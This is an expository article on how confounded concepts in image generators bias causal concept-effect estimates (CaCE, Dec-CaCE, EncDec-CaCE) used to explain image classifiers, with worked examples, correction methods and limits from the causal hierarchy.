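# Confounded concepts in image generators used to explain classifiers

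## Measuring a concept's effect with generated images

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for each of several labels, such as "bicycle" or "bathroom". Most classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's internal numbers why a picture got a given score. Some researchers explain classifiers using concepts, which are features of an image that a person can name, such as "contains a car" or "blonde hair". They measure how much a concept matters by comparing the classifier's output on images with and without it. Pairs of photographs that differ in only one concept hardly exist, so researchers make image pairs with a generator, a model that has learned from many images to produce new ones. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the generator changes the chosen concept and no others.

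*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Shalit and Kim, 2019) gives the standard example. A classifier learns to label bicycles from photographs in which the presence of cars and bicycles has a correlation of 0.8. The photographs are varied enough, and the network powerful enough, that its bicycle score does not depend on cars, so editing the cars out of the bicycle pictures hardly changes the score. Many explanation methods will still list "car" among the reasons for the label, because they measure whether cars and high bicycle scores occur together.

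TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, shows how confounding arises. The user collects images with and without the concept, runs them through the network up to an intermediate layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activations. The classifier's coefficients form a vector, which the method treats as the concept's direction inside the network. The TCAV score is the share of test images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for the label. If most of the car pictures also contain a bicycle, the vector that best separates car pictures from the rest will partly represent bicycles, and a step along it raises the bicycle score for reasons unrelated to cars.

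In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) may have encountered the same problem with a classifier that sorts celebrity portraits into "attractive" and "not attractive". For men with arched eyebrows whom the classifier had labeled "not attractive", TCAV indicated that a step away from arched eyebrows would raise the "attractive" score in about 1% of images. When the researchers used a generator to remove the arch, the classifier changed its label to "attractive" for 21% of the young men in this group. They suggest that correlated concepts could explain the disagreement. This is only weak evidence, because TCAV measures whether a tiny step would raise or lower the score, while the generated images test a full change, and nobody knows the true effect for this classifier.

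### Selecting images and changing them

The bicycle case is an example of confounding, in which two things vary together because of a shared cause or the way someone collected the data, and an observer mistakes one for the effect of the other. City streets have both cars and bicycles, so the two will be correlated in a collection with many street scenes, even if no car caused a bicycle to appear.

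The simplest measure of a concept's importance walks straight into this. Goyal and colleagues use it as a baseline under the name ConExp, for conditional expectation. Write $I$ for an image, $f(I)$ for the classifier's score on it, and $C$ for a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0). Then

$$\text{ConExp}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 0],$$

which is the average score on images that have the concept minus the average score on images that lack it. Suppose that half of the photographs contain a car, half contain a bicycle, and the correlation is 0.8. It follows that 90% of the car pictures contain a bicycle, against 10% of the pictures without a car. Suppose also that the classifier is perfect, with a score of 1 whenever there is a bicycle and 0 otherwise. Its average bicycle score is 0.9 on the car pictures and 0.1 on the rest, so ConExp for "car"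 comes to 0.8. Adding or removing a car would never have changed a single score.

The researcher wants to know the effect of an intervention, written $do(C = 1)$, which sets a concept from outside and leaves everything that does not depend on it unchanged. Bjøru and colleagues describe an intervention as assigning a value to a variable and breaking the dependence between that variable and its own causes, so that it simulates an action rather than a change in what one observes. For example, putting a car into a photograph, whatever the street looked like before, is an intervention, while selecting all the photographs that already contain a car is conditioning.

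An intervention on a concept also changes whatever that concept causes. If age turns hair grey, then setting a person's age to "old" should also turn some hair grey, and any change in the classifier's output caused by the grey hair counts toward the effect of age. But if cars merely tend to appear where bicycles do, setting "bicycle" to present must leave the cars unchanged.

### The process that makes the images

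To define the effect of an intervention one needs some account of how concepts become pixels. Goyal and colleagues write it as

$$I = g(C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_k, \varepsilon).$$

Here $C_0$ is the concept under study, $C_1$ to $C_k$ are the other concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, which covers everything about the image that the concepts don't determine. The function $g$ is the process that produces the image. For a photograph, this process includes the objects, the lighting, the choice of angle, the camera and its signal processing. The concepts may depend on one another and on unrecorded common causes. The classifier's output depends on the concepts only through the image. Anyone with access to the classifier can compute its output from the image exactly, but $g$ is complicated and, for natural photographs, unknown.

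The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is then the average change in the classifier's output when one sets the concept to present instead of absent:

$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)].$$

Statisticians call CaCE the average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment and the classifier's score as the outcome. In the example with the perfect bicycle classifier, CaCE for "car" is 0, while ConExp is 0.8. Researchers can average over any images they care about, including ones that weren't used to train the classifier. To find out what drives a classifier's mistakes, for example, they can average over only the misclassified images.

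CaCE is undefined without the subscript $g$, because it depends on the process that generates the images as well as on the classifier. The classifier is a fixed function of pixels, and "add a bicycle" doesn't specify a change to the pixels until something determines where the bicycle goes, how large it is, what it covers and whether anyone is riding it. For the same classifier, a process that pastes the same cut-out bicycle into the same corner of every picture may give a different CaCE from the process by which people photograph streets, and both values would be correct.

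The measured effect can also depend on the causal relations assumed among the concepts, even when the classifier and image generator stay the same. Bjøru and colleagues looked at young women without makeup whom their classifier had scored as not attractive, and estimated the probability that adding makeup would change the classification. The estimate was 0.41 when they assumed makeup could also affect whether a nose looks pointed or eyebrows look arched, and 0.35 when they treated all the concepts as independent. This probability is not a CaCE, but a CaCE depends on causal assumptions in the same way. They derived their causal graph, a diagram of which concepts affect which, partly from patterns in the data and partly by using a language model to choose the directions of the arrows.

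There is a way to estimate the effect without making any new images. One compares images that agree on all the other concepts and differ only in $C_0$, and then averages over the combinations in proportion to how often they occur:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = c_0)] = \sum_{\vec{c}} \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C_0 = c_0, \vec{c}\,]\; p(\vec{c}\,).$$

In the example above, the score is 1 for pictures with a bicycle and 0 for pictures without one, whether or not there is a car, so the spurious 0.8 disappears. The formula, called backdoor adjustment, is correct only if $\vec{c}$ includes every concept that affects both the image and $C_0$. Goyal and colleagues admit that nobody can guarantee this, but they believe that controlling for some of the confounding is usually better than controlling for none. The formula also requires pictures of every combination of concepts, and with a few dozen concepts,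 most combinations will have none.

For some concepts, a researcher can edit the images directly instead of relying on statistics. For example, they can brighten every image and run the classifier again. They can also paste in a cropped object, though this is crude. These methods don't work well for changing age or for making a bicycle look convincing on a particular street, so researchers use the generator as a learned stand-in for $g$.

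### How a request becomes an image

The generator in the original work is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks that learn together. The decoder turns a short list of numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Attribute2Image*, describe generation with such a model as two steps: draw $z$ at random from a simple bell-shaped distribution, then decode it together with the requested attributes. (For faces they used a list of 73 attributes, covering age, expression, hair and so on.) The encoder is the network that makes this learnable. During training it receives a real image with its attributes $y$ and returns a mean and a spread for $z$; the decoder takes a $z$ from that range, plus the same attributes, and has to reproduce the image. Training maximises

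$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid I, y)}[\log p(I \mid y, z)] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid I, y)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards faithful reproduction. The second penalises the distance between the encoder's codes and the bell-shaped distribution, so that a code drawn at random will also decode to a plausible image. The decoder receives the attributes separately, and ideally $z$ carries only what they leave out, such as pose and background. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that these models tend to produce blurry pictures because, when several training images share a code, the decoder minimises squared error by producing their average.

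A conditional diffusion model generates an image in many small steps. Training starts by adding noise to real images, $x_t = a_t x_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_t^2}\,\varepsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $a_t$ shrinks toward zero as the step number $t$ grows, until only noise is left. A network receives the noisy image, the step number and the original image's labels, and learns to estimate the noise. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise given the requested labels, and the model removes part of it. Large shapes form first and details later. *Generative Models* (2026) presents this use of labels in both training and generation as the basic recipe for guided models of this family. The network therefore learns what to generate for "bicycle" only from the training images with that label.

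Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), added a way to turn up the strength of a request. A single network learns to work both with and without labels, because training now and then replaces the labels with an empty token (about one time in ten is typical, according to Lai and colleagues). At generation the program computes both noise estimates and combines them:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \omega\,\varepsilon(x_t, \text{labels}) + (1 - \omega)\,\varepsilon(x_t, \text{none}).$$

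With $\omega = 1$ this is the plain conditional model. Larger values push the image further toward whatever distinguishes pictures with that label from pictures in general, and reduce variety somewhat. In the photographs of the opening example, cars are one of the things that distinguish bicycle pictures.

### Dec-CaCE and EncDec-CaCE

Goyal and colleagues train their autoencoder on images labeled with both the class $l$ that the classifier predicts and the concept $C$ under study. They then estimate CaCE in two ways.

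Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. Draw a code $z$ and fix a class label. Decode once with the concept present and once with it absent, run the classifier on both pictures, and subtract. Then repeat for many codes and average. With $\hat g$ for the decoder,

$$\text{Dec-CaCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f\big(\hat g(z_i, C = 1, l)\big) - f\big(\hat g(z_i, C = 0, l)\big)\Big].$$

Reusing the same code is important because it leaves the switch as the only difference in the decoder's input. Two independent draws would also differ in background, angle and much else. The calculation uses no real photographs after training, so the method cannot explain the score of any particular photograph.

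EncDec-CaCE measures a concept's effect for a single image. It starts from a real image and its class and concept labels. The encoder infers which codes could have produced the image, and the decoder uses one of them to redraw the image with the concept flipped. The result is a counterfactual image, which shows how the original would have looked had that one concept been different. The effect is the classifier's score on the version with the concept minus its score on the version without it. Averaging these effects over any set of images, such as the whole test set or only the images the classifier got wrong, gives the effect for the set.

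EncDec-CaCE compares a photograph with a network's output, so anything the network does to every picture, such as blurring it, can end up in the measured effect. Dec-CaCE largely avoids this problem. Bjøru and colleagues warn of a subtler version with StarGAN, a generator that edits a photograph directly to fit a list of labels. Their portraits are labelled only as young or not young, and StarGAN redraws each face as one or the other. Someone close to the boundary may come out looking younger even when the user didn't ask to change age. If the classifier's output then changes, the explanation attributes the change to the concept the user meant to edit. Decoding the same code with the original label as well, then comparing the two decoded pictures, would remove much of this error.

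Goyal and colleagues also tried having the autoencoder generate embeddings instead of pixels. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that an intermediate layer of the classifier computes from an image, and they are smaller and easier to learn than the images themselves. However, this method requires access to the classifier's internals, and the user can no longer spot a stray car by looking at the output.

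The same approach works with generators other than autoencoders. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) note that diffusion models have gradually been replacing older generators in this kind of work, and they use one to build the equivalent of EncDec-CaCE's image-making step. Their version of the diffusion process has no randomness, so it can run in either direction. Running it backward on a photograph, with the photograph's own labels, produces a particular noise pattern (abduction). The user then changes the concept, along with any other concepts it affects (action), and runs the model forward from the same noise (prediction). If the user changes nothing, a perfect noise estimator would reproduce the original picture. However, the noise pattern mostly holds low-level structure and does not explicitly preserve what makes a face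 recognisable as the same person, so they add an encoder whose output stays fixed throughout the forward run.

### Whose correlation is it?

In tests on images where the researchers could work out the true effect, the autoencoder estimates were mostly closer to it than ConExp's. Goyal and colleagues state that the estimate is good only to the extent that the generator captures the real process and the labels include every important confounder. In the revised paper, they illustrate the failure with their own example, in which the generator may draw cars when the request is for bicycles. The generator learned from the same kind of photographs that misled the correlation-based methods, and it had no other information about which objects belong together by nature and which only tend to appear together.

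The correlation between bicycles and cars raises two separate questions. The first is whether the classifier's score changes when a car appears and everything else stays the same. The second is whether the generator adds a car when the user has switched only "bicycle". Either can happen without the other. Suppose a classifier detects cars and does not react to bicycles, and it is tested with a generator that has a label for bicycles but none for cars. If the generator adds cars along with the bicycles, the car score goes up, and the calculation shows an effect of bicycles on the car classifier. This result is wrong even though the arithmetic is right and each picture may look natural. The error comes from leakage, which is a change the generator makes to a concept that nobody asked to change. A classifier that really did respond to bicycles could produce the same number with a generator that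 has no leakage.

Adding the second concept to the request helps in principle. Bjøru and colleagues think it plausible that a generator with "young" as its only label would learn to add grey hair whenever it ages a face. Their framework would treat that as an error, even though age does turn hair grey, because a separate causal model is supposed to determine when the hair changes. Once grey hair has its own label, training penalises the generator for mixing up the two. They looked at the pictures to judge whether the generator had learned to keep them apart.

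## How a well-fitted generator biases the measured effect

Better training can increase leakage for a concept that has no label of its own, because a generator that reproduces its training images more faithfully also reproduces their correlations. With a perfect fit, the estimate from generated images equals ConExp, the conditional difference it was meant to improve on.

### From perfect fit to ConExp

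Suppose the generator $\hat g$ receives a request $c$ for one concept, present (1) or absent (0), together with random noise $z$. The program draws $z$ in the same way whatever the request. Call the fit perfect if the images generated for each request have exactly the same distribution as the real images with that label:

$$\hat g(z, c) \sim p(I \mid C = c), \qquad c = 0, 1.$$

With enough draws of $z$, Dec-CaCE then settles at

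$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(\hat g(z,1)) - f(\hat g(z,0))\big] &= \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(\hat g(z,1))\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(\hat g(z,0))\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C=0] = \text{ConExp}.
\end{aligned}$$

The top line holds because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, and the bottom line follows from assuming that the generator fits the data perfectly. Neither line involves an intervention. If bicycles appear alongside cars in the training photographs, then $p(I \mid C = 1)$ includes images with bicycles, and a generator that left them out would fit the data worse.

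Training pushes generators toward this limit. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones, and proves that the best possible generator of its design samples from the distribution of real images given the labels. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, 2026) describes the same outcome for ordinary conditional diffusion models. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (Chen, Ruan and Zhang, 2026) tests an autoencoder, a diffusion model and a generator trained against a second network. All three were trained on deliberately confounded images and stayed close to the correlation in the data.

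Dec-CaCE uses the same $z$ for both images of a pair, but this doesn't prevent a bicycle from appearing in only one of them. Let $z$ be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and suppose bicycles appear in 90% of the images generated with a car and 10% of those without. A generator can fit these proportions by including a bicycle whenever $z$ is below 0.9 if the request includes a car, and whenever $z$ is below 0.1 if it doesn't. For $z$ between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80% of draws, the image with the car has a bicycle and the image without the car doesn't. Sharing $z$ reduces the number of pairs needed for a stable estimate, but the estimate converges to the same value as with independent draws.

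EncDec-CaCE, which starts from real photographs, has the same limit if the encoder is also exact. The codes it produces from all the car photographs, taken together, then have the same distribution as codes drawn at random. Decoding them with the car switched off gives images distributed like the real photographs without cars, so the average difference is again ConExp. The difference for a single photograph can be larger or smaller than this average.

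Real generators don't fit their data perfectly, and some of their errors reduce the bias. For example, an autoencoder might store the bicycle in its latent code, so that the car switch doesn't affect it. Codes drawn at random would then produce bicycles equally often with and without a car, which would remove the leakage. But this generator would draw cars without bicycles far more often than they appear in the photographs, and its training objective penalises that. If bicycles appear in 90% of photographs with a car and 10% of those without, and half the photographs contain cars, the penalty is only about half a bit per image. That is tiny compared with the penalty for errors in reproducing thousands of pixels, so two autoencoders could score almost equally well in training and give very different estimates.

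### What the class label adjusts for

Because their generator also receives the class label $L$, Goyal and colleagues describe it as approximating $p(I \mid C, L)$. Repeating the derivation with the label fixed at $l$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 1, L = l] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 0, L = l],$$

and averaging over the labels in proportion to their frequency gives the backdoor adjustment with $L$ as the only concept adjusted for. This can be a large improvement on ConExp. If the class is "bicycle" and the concept is "car", the program holds the bicycle fixed while it switches the car. In Goyal and colleagues' test pictures of colored bars, the color is the concept and the orientation is the class, so the class label accounts for the whole correlation.

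The adjustment does not correct for a third concept that is correlated with cars within a class. Street photographs with bicycles and cars probably show more asphalt than photographs with bicycles alone. If asphalt raises the bicycle score and is not labeled, the estimated effect of cars will include some of the effect of asphalt, and a better-fitted generator will reproduce the asphalt more reliably.

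Holding the class fixed can also remove part of a real effect. Suppose annotators label a picture "street" if it contains a car or a bicycle, cars and bicycles each appear in half the pictures independently of each other, and the classifier reproduces the label perfectly. Adding a car to every picture gives an average street score of 1, and removing all cars gives 0.5, so the true effect is 0.5. But if the program requests "street" without a car, a well-fitted generator has to include a bicycle. The score is then 1 with or without a car, so the measured effect is 0.

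### A worked example

Suppose the bicycle score is

$$f = 0.05 + 0.80\,\text{bicycle} + 0.10\,\text{car},$$

where each word stands for 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if it is not. The concept under test is "car", and cars don't cause bicycles to appear, so the true effect is 0.10. The generator has a label for cars only.

If 90% of the images generated with a car contain a bicycle, their average score is $0.05 + 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.87$. If 10% of the images without a car contain one, theirs is $0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13$. The measured effect is 0.74, more than seven times the true one. Other proportions give other errors:

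| Bicycles in images requested with a car | Bicycles in images requested without a car | Requested cars that appear | Measured effect of "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 100% | 0.74 |
| 70% | 30% | 100% | 0.42 |
| 70% | 30% | 60% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 90% | 100% | −0.54 |

When the generator draws only 60% of the requested cars, and none without a request, the car's own contribution falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The total moves closer to the truth, but only because the missing cars happen to offset part of the leakage. When the correlation is reversed, a researcher using this calculation would conclude that cars strongly lower the bicycle score, although they raise it slightly.

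A correlation and an effect can also have opposite signs in photographs of people. Chen and colleagues selected celebrity portraits so that heavy makeup appeared on 31% of the young faces and 46% of the others. In a comparison set where they made youth independent of the hidden cause they had used to create the correlation, the rates were 46% for young faces and 33% for the others.

For any classifier that adds up separate contributions, $f = a + \sum_j b_j C_j$, write $r_j(c)$ for the share of generated images that contain concept $j$ when the request for $C_0$ is $c$, and $\Delta_j = r_j(1) - r_j(0)$. The measured effect is $\sum_j b_j \Delta_j$. If $C_0$ has no real effect on the other concepts, the true effect is $b_0$, so the error is

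$$\text{bias} = -\,b_0\,(1 - \Delta_0) + \sum_{j \neq 0} b_j\,\Delta_j.$$

The $b_0$ term is the loss from requests that fail. The sum is the leakage, with each concept's change weighted by how strongly the classifier responds to it. Leakage in a concept that doesn't affect the classifier adds no bias, and leaks with opposite signs can cancel. An accurate estimate therefore doesn't prove that the generator changed only one concept.

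Leakage distorts estimates most for concepts with little influence of their own. The reverse of the example is to test "bicycle" with a generator that adds cars at the same 90% and 10% rates. The estimate is then $0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.88$, which is 10% above the true effect of 0.80, whereas the same correlation inflated the effect of "car" sevenfold.

How much leakage should one expect from a given correlation? Reddy (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, uses the correlation between attributes as a measure of confounding and notes that generating counterfactual images gets harder as confounding increases. In the formula above, however, the size of the error depends on $\Delta_j$, which for a perfectly fitted generator with one label is

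$$\Delta_j = \rho_j\,\sqrt{\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{p_0(1-p_0)}}.$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the two concepts, and $p_j$ and $p_0$ are the shares of photographs that contain them. The leak is the same in both directions only when these shares are equal or add up to 1. Suppose half the photographs contain a car, a tenth contain a bicycle, and the correlation is 0.3. Requesting a car then raises the share of images with bicycles from 1% to 19%, while requesting a bicycle raises the share with cars from 45% to 95%. This modest correlation therefore produces a leak of 18 percentage points when the request is for a car and 50 when it is for a bicycle, the rarer object.

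Strong guidance can also make a diffusion model exaggerate the correlation in its data. If it raised the share of bicycles with a car to 98% and lowered the share without one to 2%, the measured effect of "car" would be 0.87, further from the true effect than ConExp. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports such unwanted changes in medical images.

### When concepts interact

Most classifiers don't just add up contributions. A score can't exceed 1, so a car may raise it a little in a picture without a bicycle and do nothing in a picture that already has one. We can include this in the example by subtracting 0.10 from the score whenever both objects are present. A car then adds 0.10 without a bicycle and 0 with one, so its true average effect is 0.05 if half the pictures contain bicycles and 0.09 if a tenth do.

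With bicycles at 90% and 10%, the measured effect is 0.65. Adding the true average of 0.05 to the leakage of 0.64 would give 0.69, so the simple formula no longer works. Write $v$ for a combination of the other concepts, $m(c, v)$ for the average score given the requested concept and that combination, and $q(v \mid c)$ for how often the generator produces the combination. If every request succeeds, the measured effect is

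$$\sum_v q(v \mid 1)\,\big[m(1,v) - m(0,v)\big] \;+\; \sum_v m(0,v)\,\big[q(v \mid 1) - q(v \mid 0)\big].$$

The left-hand sum, 0.01, is a real effect of the car, but it is averaged over the generated images with cars, nine in ten of which also contain a bicycle. The right-hand sum, 0.64, is the leakage. Even if one could subtract the leakage exactly, the remaining effect would be averaged over the wrong mix of images.

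Counting each stray concept separately is also not enough, because concepts can interact. A classifier might respond to a rider and a road only when both are present. Two generators could then add riders equally often, and roads equally often, but still give different estimates because one adds both to the same image more often.

### Giving the other concepts labels

A well-fitted generator can produce the correct effect if it has labels for the confounding concepts and the program chooses those labels properly. Suppose the generator in the example also has a label for bicycles and fits perfectly. If the program requests a bicycle in half the images with a car and half of those without, the average scores are 0.55 with cars and 0.45 without, and the difference is the true 0.10. If the program requests bicycles at the rates found in the photographs, 90% with a car and 10% without, the same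 generator gives a difference of 0.74 again.

*Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand* (Rahman, Jordan and Kocaoglu, 2024) turns this into a general procedure. In the simplest case, one model learns how the confounding concepts occur together, and another learns to produce the image from those concepts and the one under study. The procedure samples the confounding concepts from the first model, regardless of the value requested for the concept under study, then gives both to the second model. The paper proves that chains of such models can sample from every interventional distribution that is identifiable, meaning that it is uniquely determined by the data and the causal graph, which the procedure needs as an input.

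Other methods change how the generator is trained. Suppose the generator receives only the car label, but the researcher has recorded which photographs contain bicycles. With cars in half the photographs and the 90% and 10% split, the researcher can count each picture of a car with a bicycle as $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ of a picture, and each picture of a car alone as $0.5/0.1 = 5$ pictures. If the pictures without cars are weighted the same way, those with bicycles carry half the total weight in each group, so the generator no longer has a correlation between cars and bicycles to learn.

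In *DoubleGen*, Luedtke and Fukumizu (2025) combine weights of this kind with a model that predicts what the missing images would look like. They ask what celebrity portraits would look like if everyone smiled. In their data, 56% of the smiling faces wear lipstick and 65% are women, compared with 38% and 52% of the other faces. A generator trained only on the smiling faces therefore makes both lipstick and women too common. These gaps are smaller than those in the bicycle example but large enough to matter. If lipstick adds 0.50 to a classifier's score for "woman", the lipstick gap alone would make smiling appear to add 0.09.

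Luedtke and Fukumizu's method is "doubly robust", meaning it can correct the confounding if either the weights or the predicted images are right. This protects against errors in modelling the recorded attributes, but not against confounding by unrecorded ones. Their proof assumes that no unrecorded attribute affects both smiling and the picture.

Sakurai and Yamanishi make the same assumption in a method that adjusts an existing diffusion model instead of training a new one. Their generator already receives both the main label and the other attributes, so weighting does not change which images are correct for each combination of labels. The weights only increase the influence of rare combinations on training.

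### Changes that the concept really causes

We have so far treated the second object in the picture as an error. But when the requested concept really causes a second concept to change, as ageing causes grey hair, that change is part of the total effect. The direct effect excludes it by holding hair colour fixed.

Suppose a classifier's score for "old" is $0.10$, plus $0.30$ for an aged face and $0.40$ for grey hair, and that ageing raises the chance of grey hair from 5% to 45%. The direct effect of age is $0.30$ and the total effect is $0.30 + 0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.46$. Now suppose that whoever assembled the photographs preferred old people with grey hair, so that 65% of the old faces have it. With a perfectly fitted generator whose only label is age, the measured effect is $0.30 + 0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.54$. Of the 60-point rise in grey hair, 40 points belong to the total effect and 20 are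 leakage. The leakage comes from how the photographs were selected, and it can't be distinguished from the effect of ageing by looking at an individual picture.

The direction of causation determines which changes are legitimate. Kocaoglu and colleagues use the example of moustaches, which depend on a person's sex. Selecting pictures with moustaches gives only men, but putting a moustache on everyone gives both men and women, because a moustache doesn't change anyone's sex. A well-fitted generator with "moustache" as its only label will turn women into men when it adds a moustache, so the measured effect of a moustache will include the effect of being male.

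*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) distinguishes three ways for a program to set related concepts before it generates an image. Applied to age and grey hair, they give different pictures:

| What the program does | Request for an old face | Request for grey hair |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the relation | Hair stays the same | Age stays the same |
| Uses the correlation, with no direction | Grey hair becomes more likely | Old age becomes more likely |
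| Uses a causal graph in which age affects hair | Grey hair becomes more likely | Age stays the same |

Training makes a generator with a single label do what the middle row describes, even though no one chose it. Ignoring the relation is correct when measuring a direct effect, but not a total one. Only the causal graph gives the right total effect for both requests, and it requires the most prior knowledge.

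Researchers who use generated images don't all measure the same effect. In Goyal and colleagues' equations, an intervention replaces one concept and leaves all the other listed concepts as they were, which gives a direct effect. Bjøru and colleagues also let the other concepts change as a result, which gives a total effect. For one portrait of a woman whom their classifier called young, making the face older without changing anything else did not change the classification. Making it older and adding grey hair or glasses changed it to "old". When they weighted these versions by how likely ageing was to bring grey hair or glasses, the probability that ageing would change the classification was 0.12. Treating the concepts as independent gave 0. Across everyone the classifier had called young, the two approaches gave 0.972 and 0.966. The choice between a total and a direct effect can therefore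 change the explanation of a single image even when it barely affects the average.

The accuracy of a measured total effect depends on the causal graph behind it. Kocaoglu and colleagues point out that a generator built on a graph with wrong arrows can match every conditional distribution in the data and still produce wrong interventional images. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) proves that observed images almost never determine how a picture would change.

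### Combinations that never occur

Even with labels for every relevant concept and a correct causal graph, a problem remains if some combinations of concepts are missing from the data. Suppose no training photograph shows a car without a bicycle. The researcher needs such images to measure the effect of a car while holding bicycles fixed, but the training objective only adds up errors over the training images, so it doesn't constrain how the generator draws them. Two generators can fit the data perfectly and still produce entirely different images when given the labels for a car without a bicycle. These images are extrapolations that depend on the design of the network and the course of its training.

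The error can be large, as the additive classifier from the worked example shows. Suppose that half the pictures contain bicycles and that "car, no bicycle" is the only combination that never occurs. Let $x$ be the average score on the images generated for that combination. The average score is then $0.475 + 0.5x$ with cars and 0.45 without, so the measured effect is $0.025 + 0.5x$. Correct images would score 0.15 and give the true effect of 0.10. If the generator instead draws the usual car with a bicycle, the score is 0.95 and the measured effect is 0.50. Since $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the measured effect can fall anywhere between 0.025 and 0.525.

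The correction methods assume that this case does not occur. Luedtke and Fukumizu require every combination of the other attributes to have some chance of occurring with a smile. Sakurai and Yamanishi require the same of their labels, because a combination that never occurs would need an infinite weight. A combination can also have some chance of occurring and still be missing from the training set. Luedtke and Fukumizu adjust for 31 yes-or-no attributes, which allow about 2.1 billion combinations, but they train on 162,770 portraits, so at most one combination in 13,000 can appear. To predict how someone would look smiling, they therefore use the 200 smiling faces with the most similar attributes, which works only if small differences in attributes make small differences to the picture.

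More photographs would help in some cases, such as cars without bicycles, which are easy to find outside the imagined collection. But Kocaoglu and colleagues mention blue eagles, which a generator could draw from separate labels for species and color but no photographer could supply for comparison. Goyal and colleagues note that changing one concept alone may be impossible when concepts exclude each other. Making a blonde person bald while keeping the hair blonde has no correct image, because a bald person has no hair to be blonde.

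Generators sometimes produce convincing pictures of combinations absent from their training data. Kocaoglu and colleagues generated images of women with moustaches after training on data that contained none, and they call the quality of such images surprising. The result shows that a network can combine what it learned separately about moustaches and women, at least for these two attributes, but not that the rest of the face stayed as it should, since the training data had no such faces for comparison.

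Rare combinations cause a milder form of the same problem. Sakurai and Yamanishi warn that generators produce distorted samples of such combinations, and the distortion may affect a classifier's output. This may have happened when Bjøru and colleagues gave a young man grey hair and their classifier's output changed to "old". They acknowledge that their grey-haired images were worse in quality than the others, probably because the training set had too few examples, and that this could have contributed to the change.

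## What images and labels cannot determine

Even with unlimited photographs, correct labels, every combination of concepts in the data and a generator that fits perfectly, the data would not determine how a particular photograph would have looked if a concept in it had been different. *Counterfactual Image Editing* proves this, and also that adding a correct causal graph doesn't solve the problem. The average effect of a concept over many photographs is easier to recover, and many explanations need only the average.

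### Three levels of question

Causal questions come in three levels, which Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation. For bicycles and cars they look like this:

- **Observation.** Of the photographs that contain a bicycle, how many contain a car?
- **Intervention.** If someone put a bicycle into every street, how many streets would contain a car?
- **Counterfactual.** This photograph shows an empty street. Would it have contained a car if it had contained a bicycle?

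ConExp is an observational measure and CaCE is an interventional one. EncDec-CaCE redraws a photograph to answer a counterfactual question.

A structural causal model can answer questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. It has a function for each concept that computes it from its direct causes and some noise. Drawing the noise and running the functions gives the observations. An intervention replaces one function with a fixed value. A counterfactual needs two runs with the same noise, one with the original function and one with the replacement. It therefore depends on how the two outcomes are related in the same individual, but a photograph shows only one of those outcomes.

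According to the causal hierarchy theorem, almost every structural causal model has an alternative that produces exactly the same observations but gives different answers about interventions and counterfactuals. The exceptions have measure zero. To extend the theorem to pictures, *Counterfactual Image Editing* keeps the function that turns concepts into pixels and replaces only the functions that relate the concepts to one another with those from such an alternative. Photographs and labels then have the same distribution under both models. The proof assumes that a picture determines its labelled concepts, so two models that predict different concepts after an edit also predict different edited pictures. Collecting more photographs of the same kind doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes their exact distribution is known.

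### Three models of grey hair

The paper illustrates this with an invented population in which 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. Take a young man without grey hair. What is the chance that he would have it if he were old? Three models that fit the population perfectly give three answers:

| How the model determines hair | Chance of grey hair once aged: young man without it now | Young man with it now | All young men |
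|---|---|---|---|
| A separate draw for each age | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Grey hair never disappears with age | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Age has no effect on hair | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

In the top row, which the paper treats as the truth, a man's hair in youth carries no information about his hair in old age, so his chance of being grey when old is 40%, the same as for all old people. In the middle row, the 20% of people who are grey when young are all grey when old, and a quarter of the others turn grey. This also makes 40% of old people grey, since $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$.

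The model in the bottom row has no arrow from age to hair. A hidden cause of both produces the same correlation, but changing a man's age leaves his hair as it was. A researcher who knows that ageing turns hair grey, and that no hidden cause links the two, can rule this model out. The other two models have the same causal graph, so knowing the graph isn't enough to choose between 0.40 and 0.25. An experiment couldn't settle it either, because if someone could age a random half of the young people, 40% of that half would have grey hair under both models.

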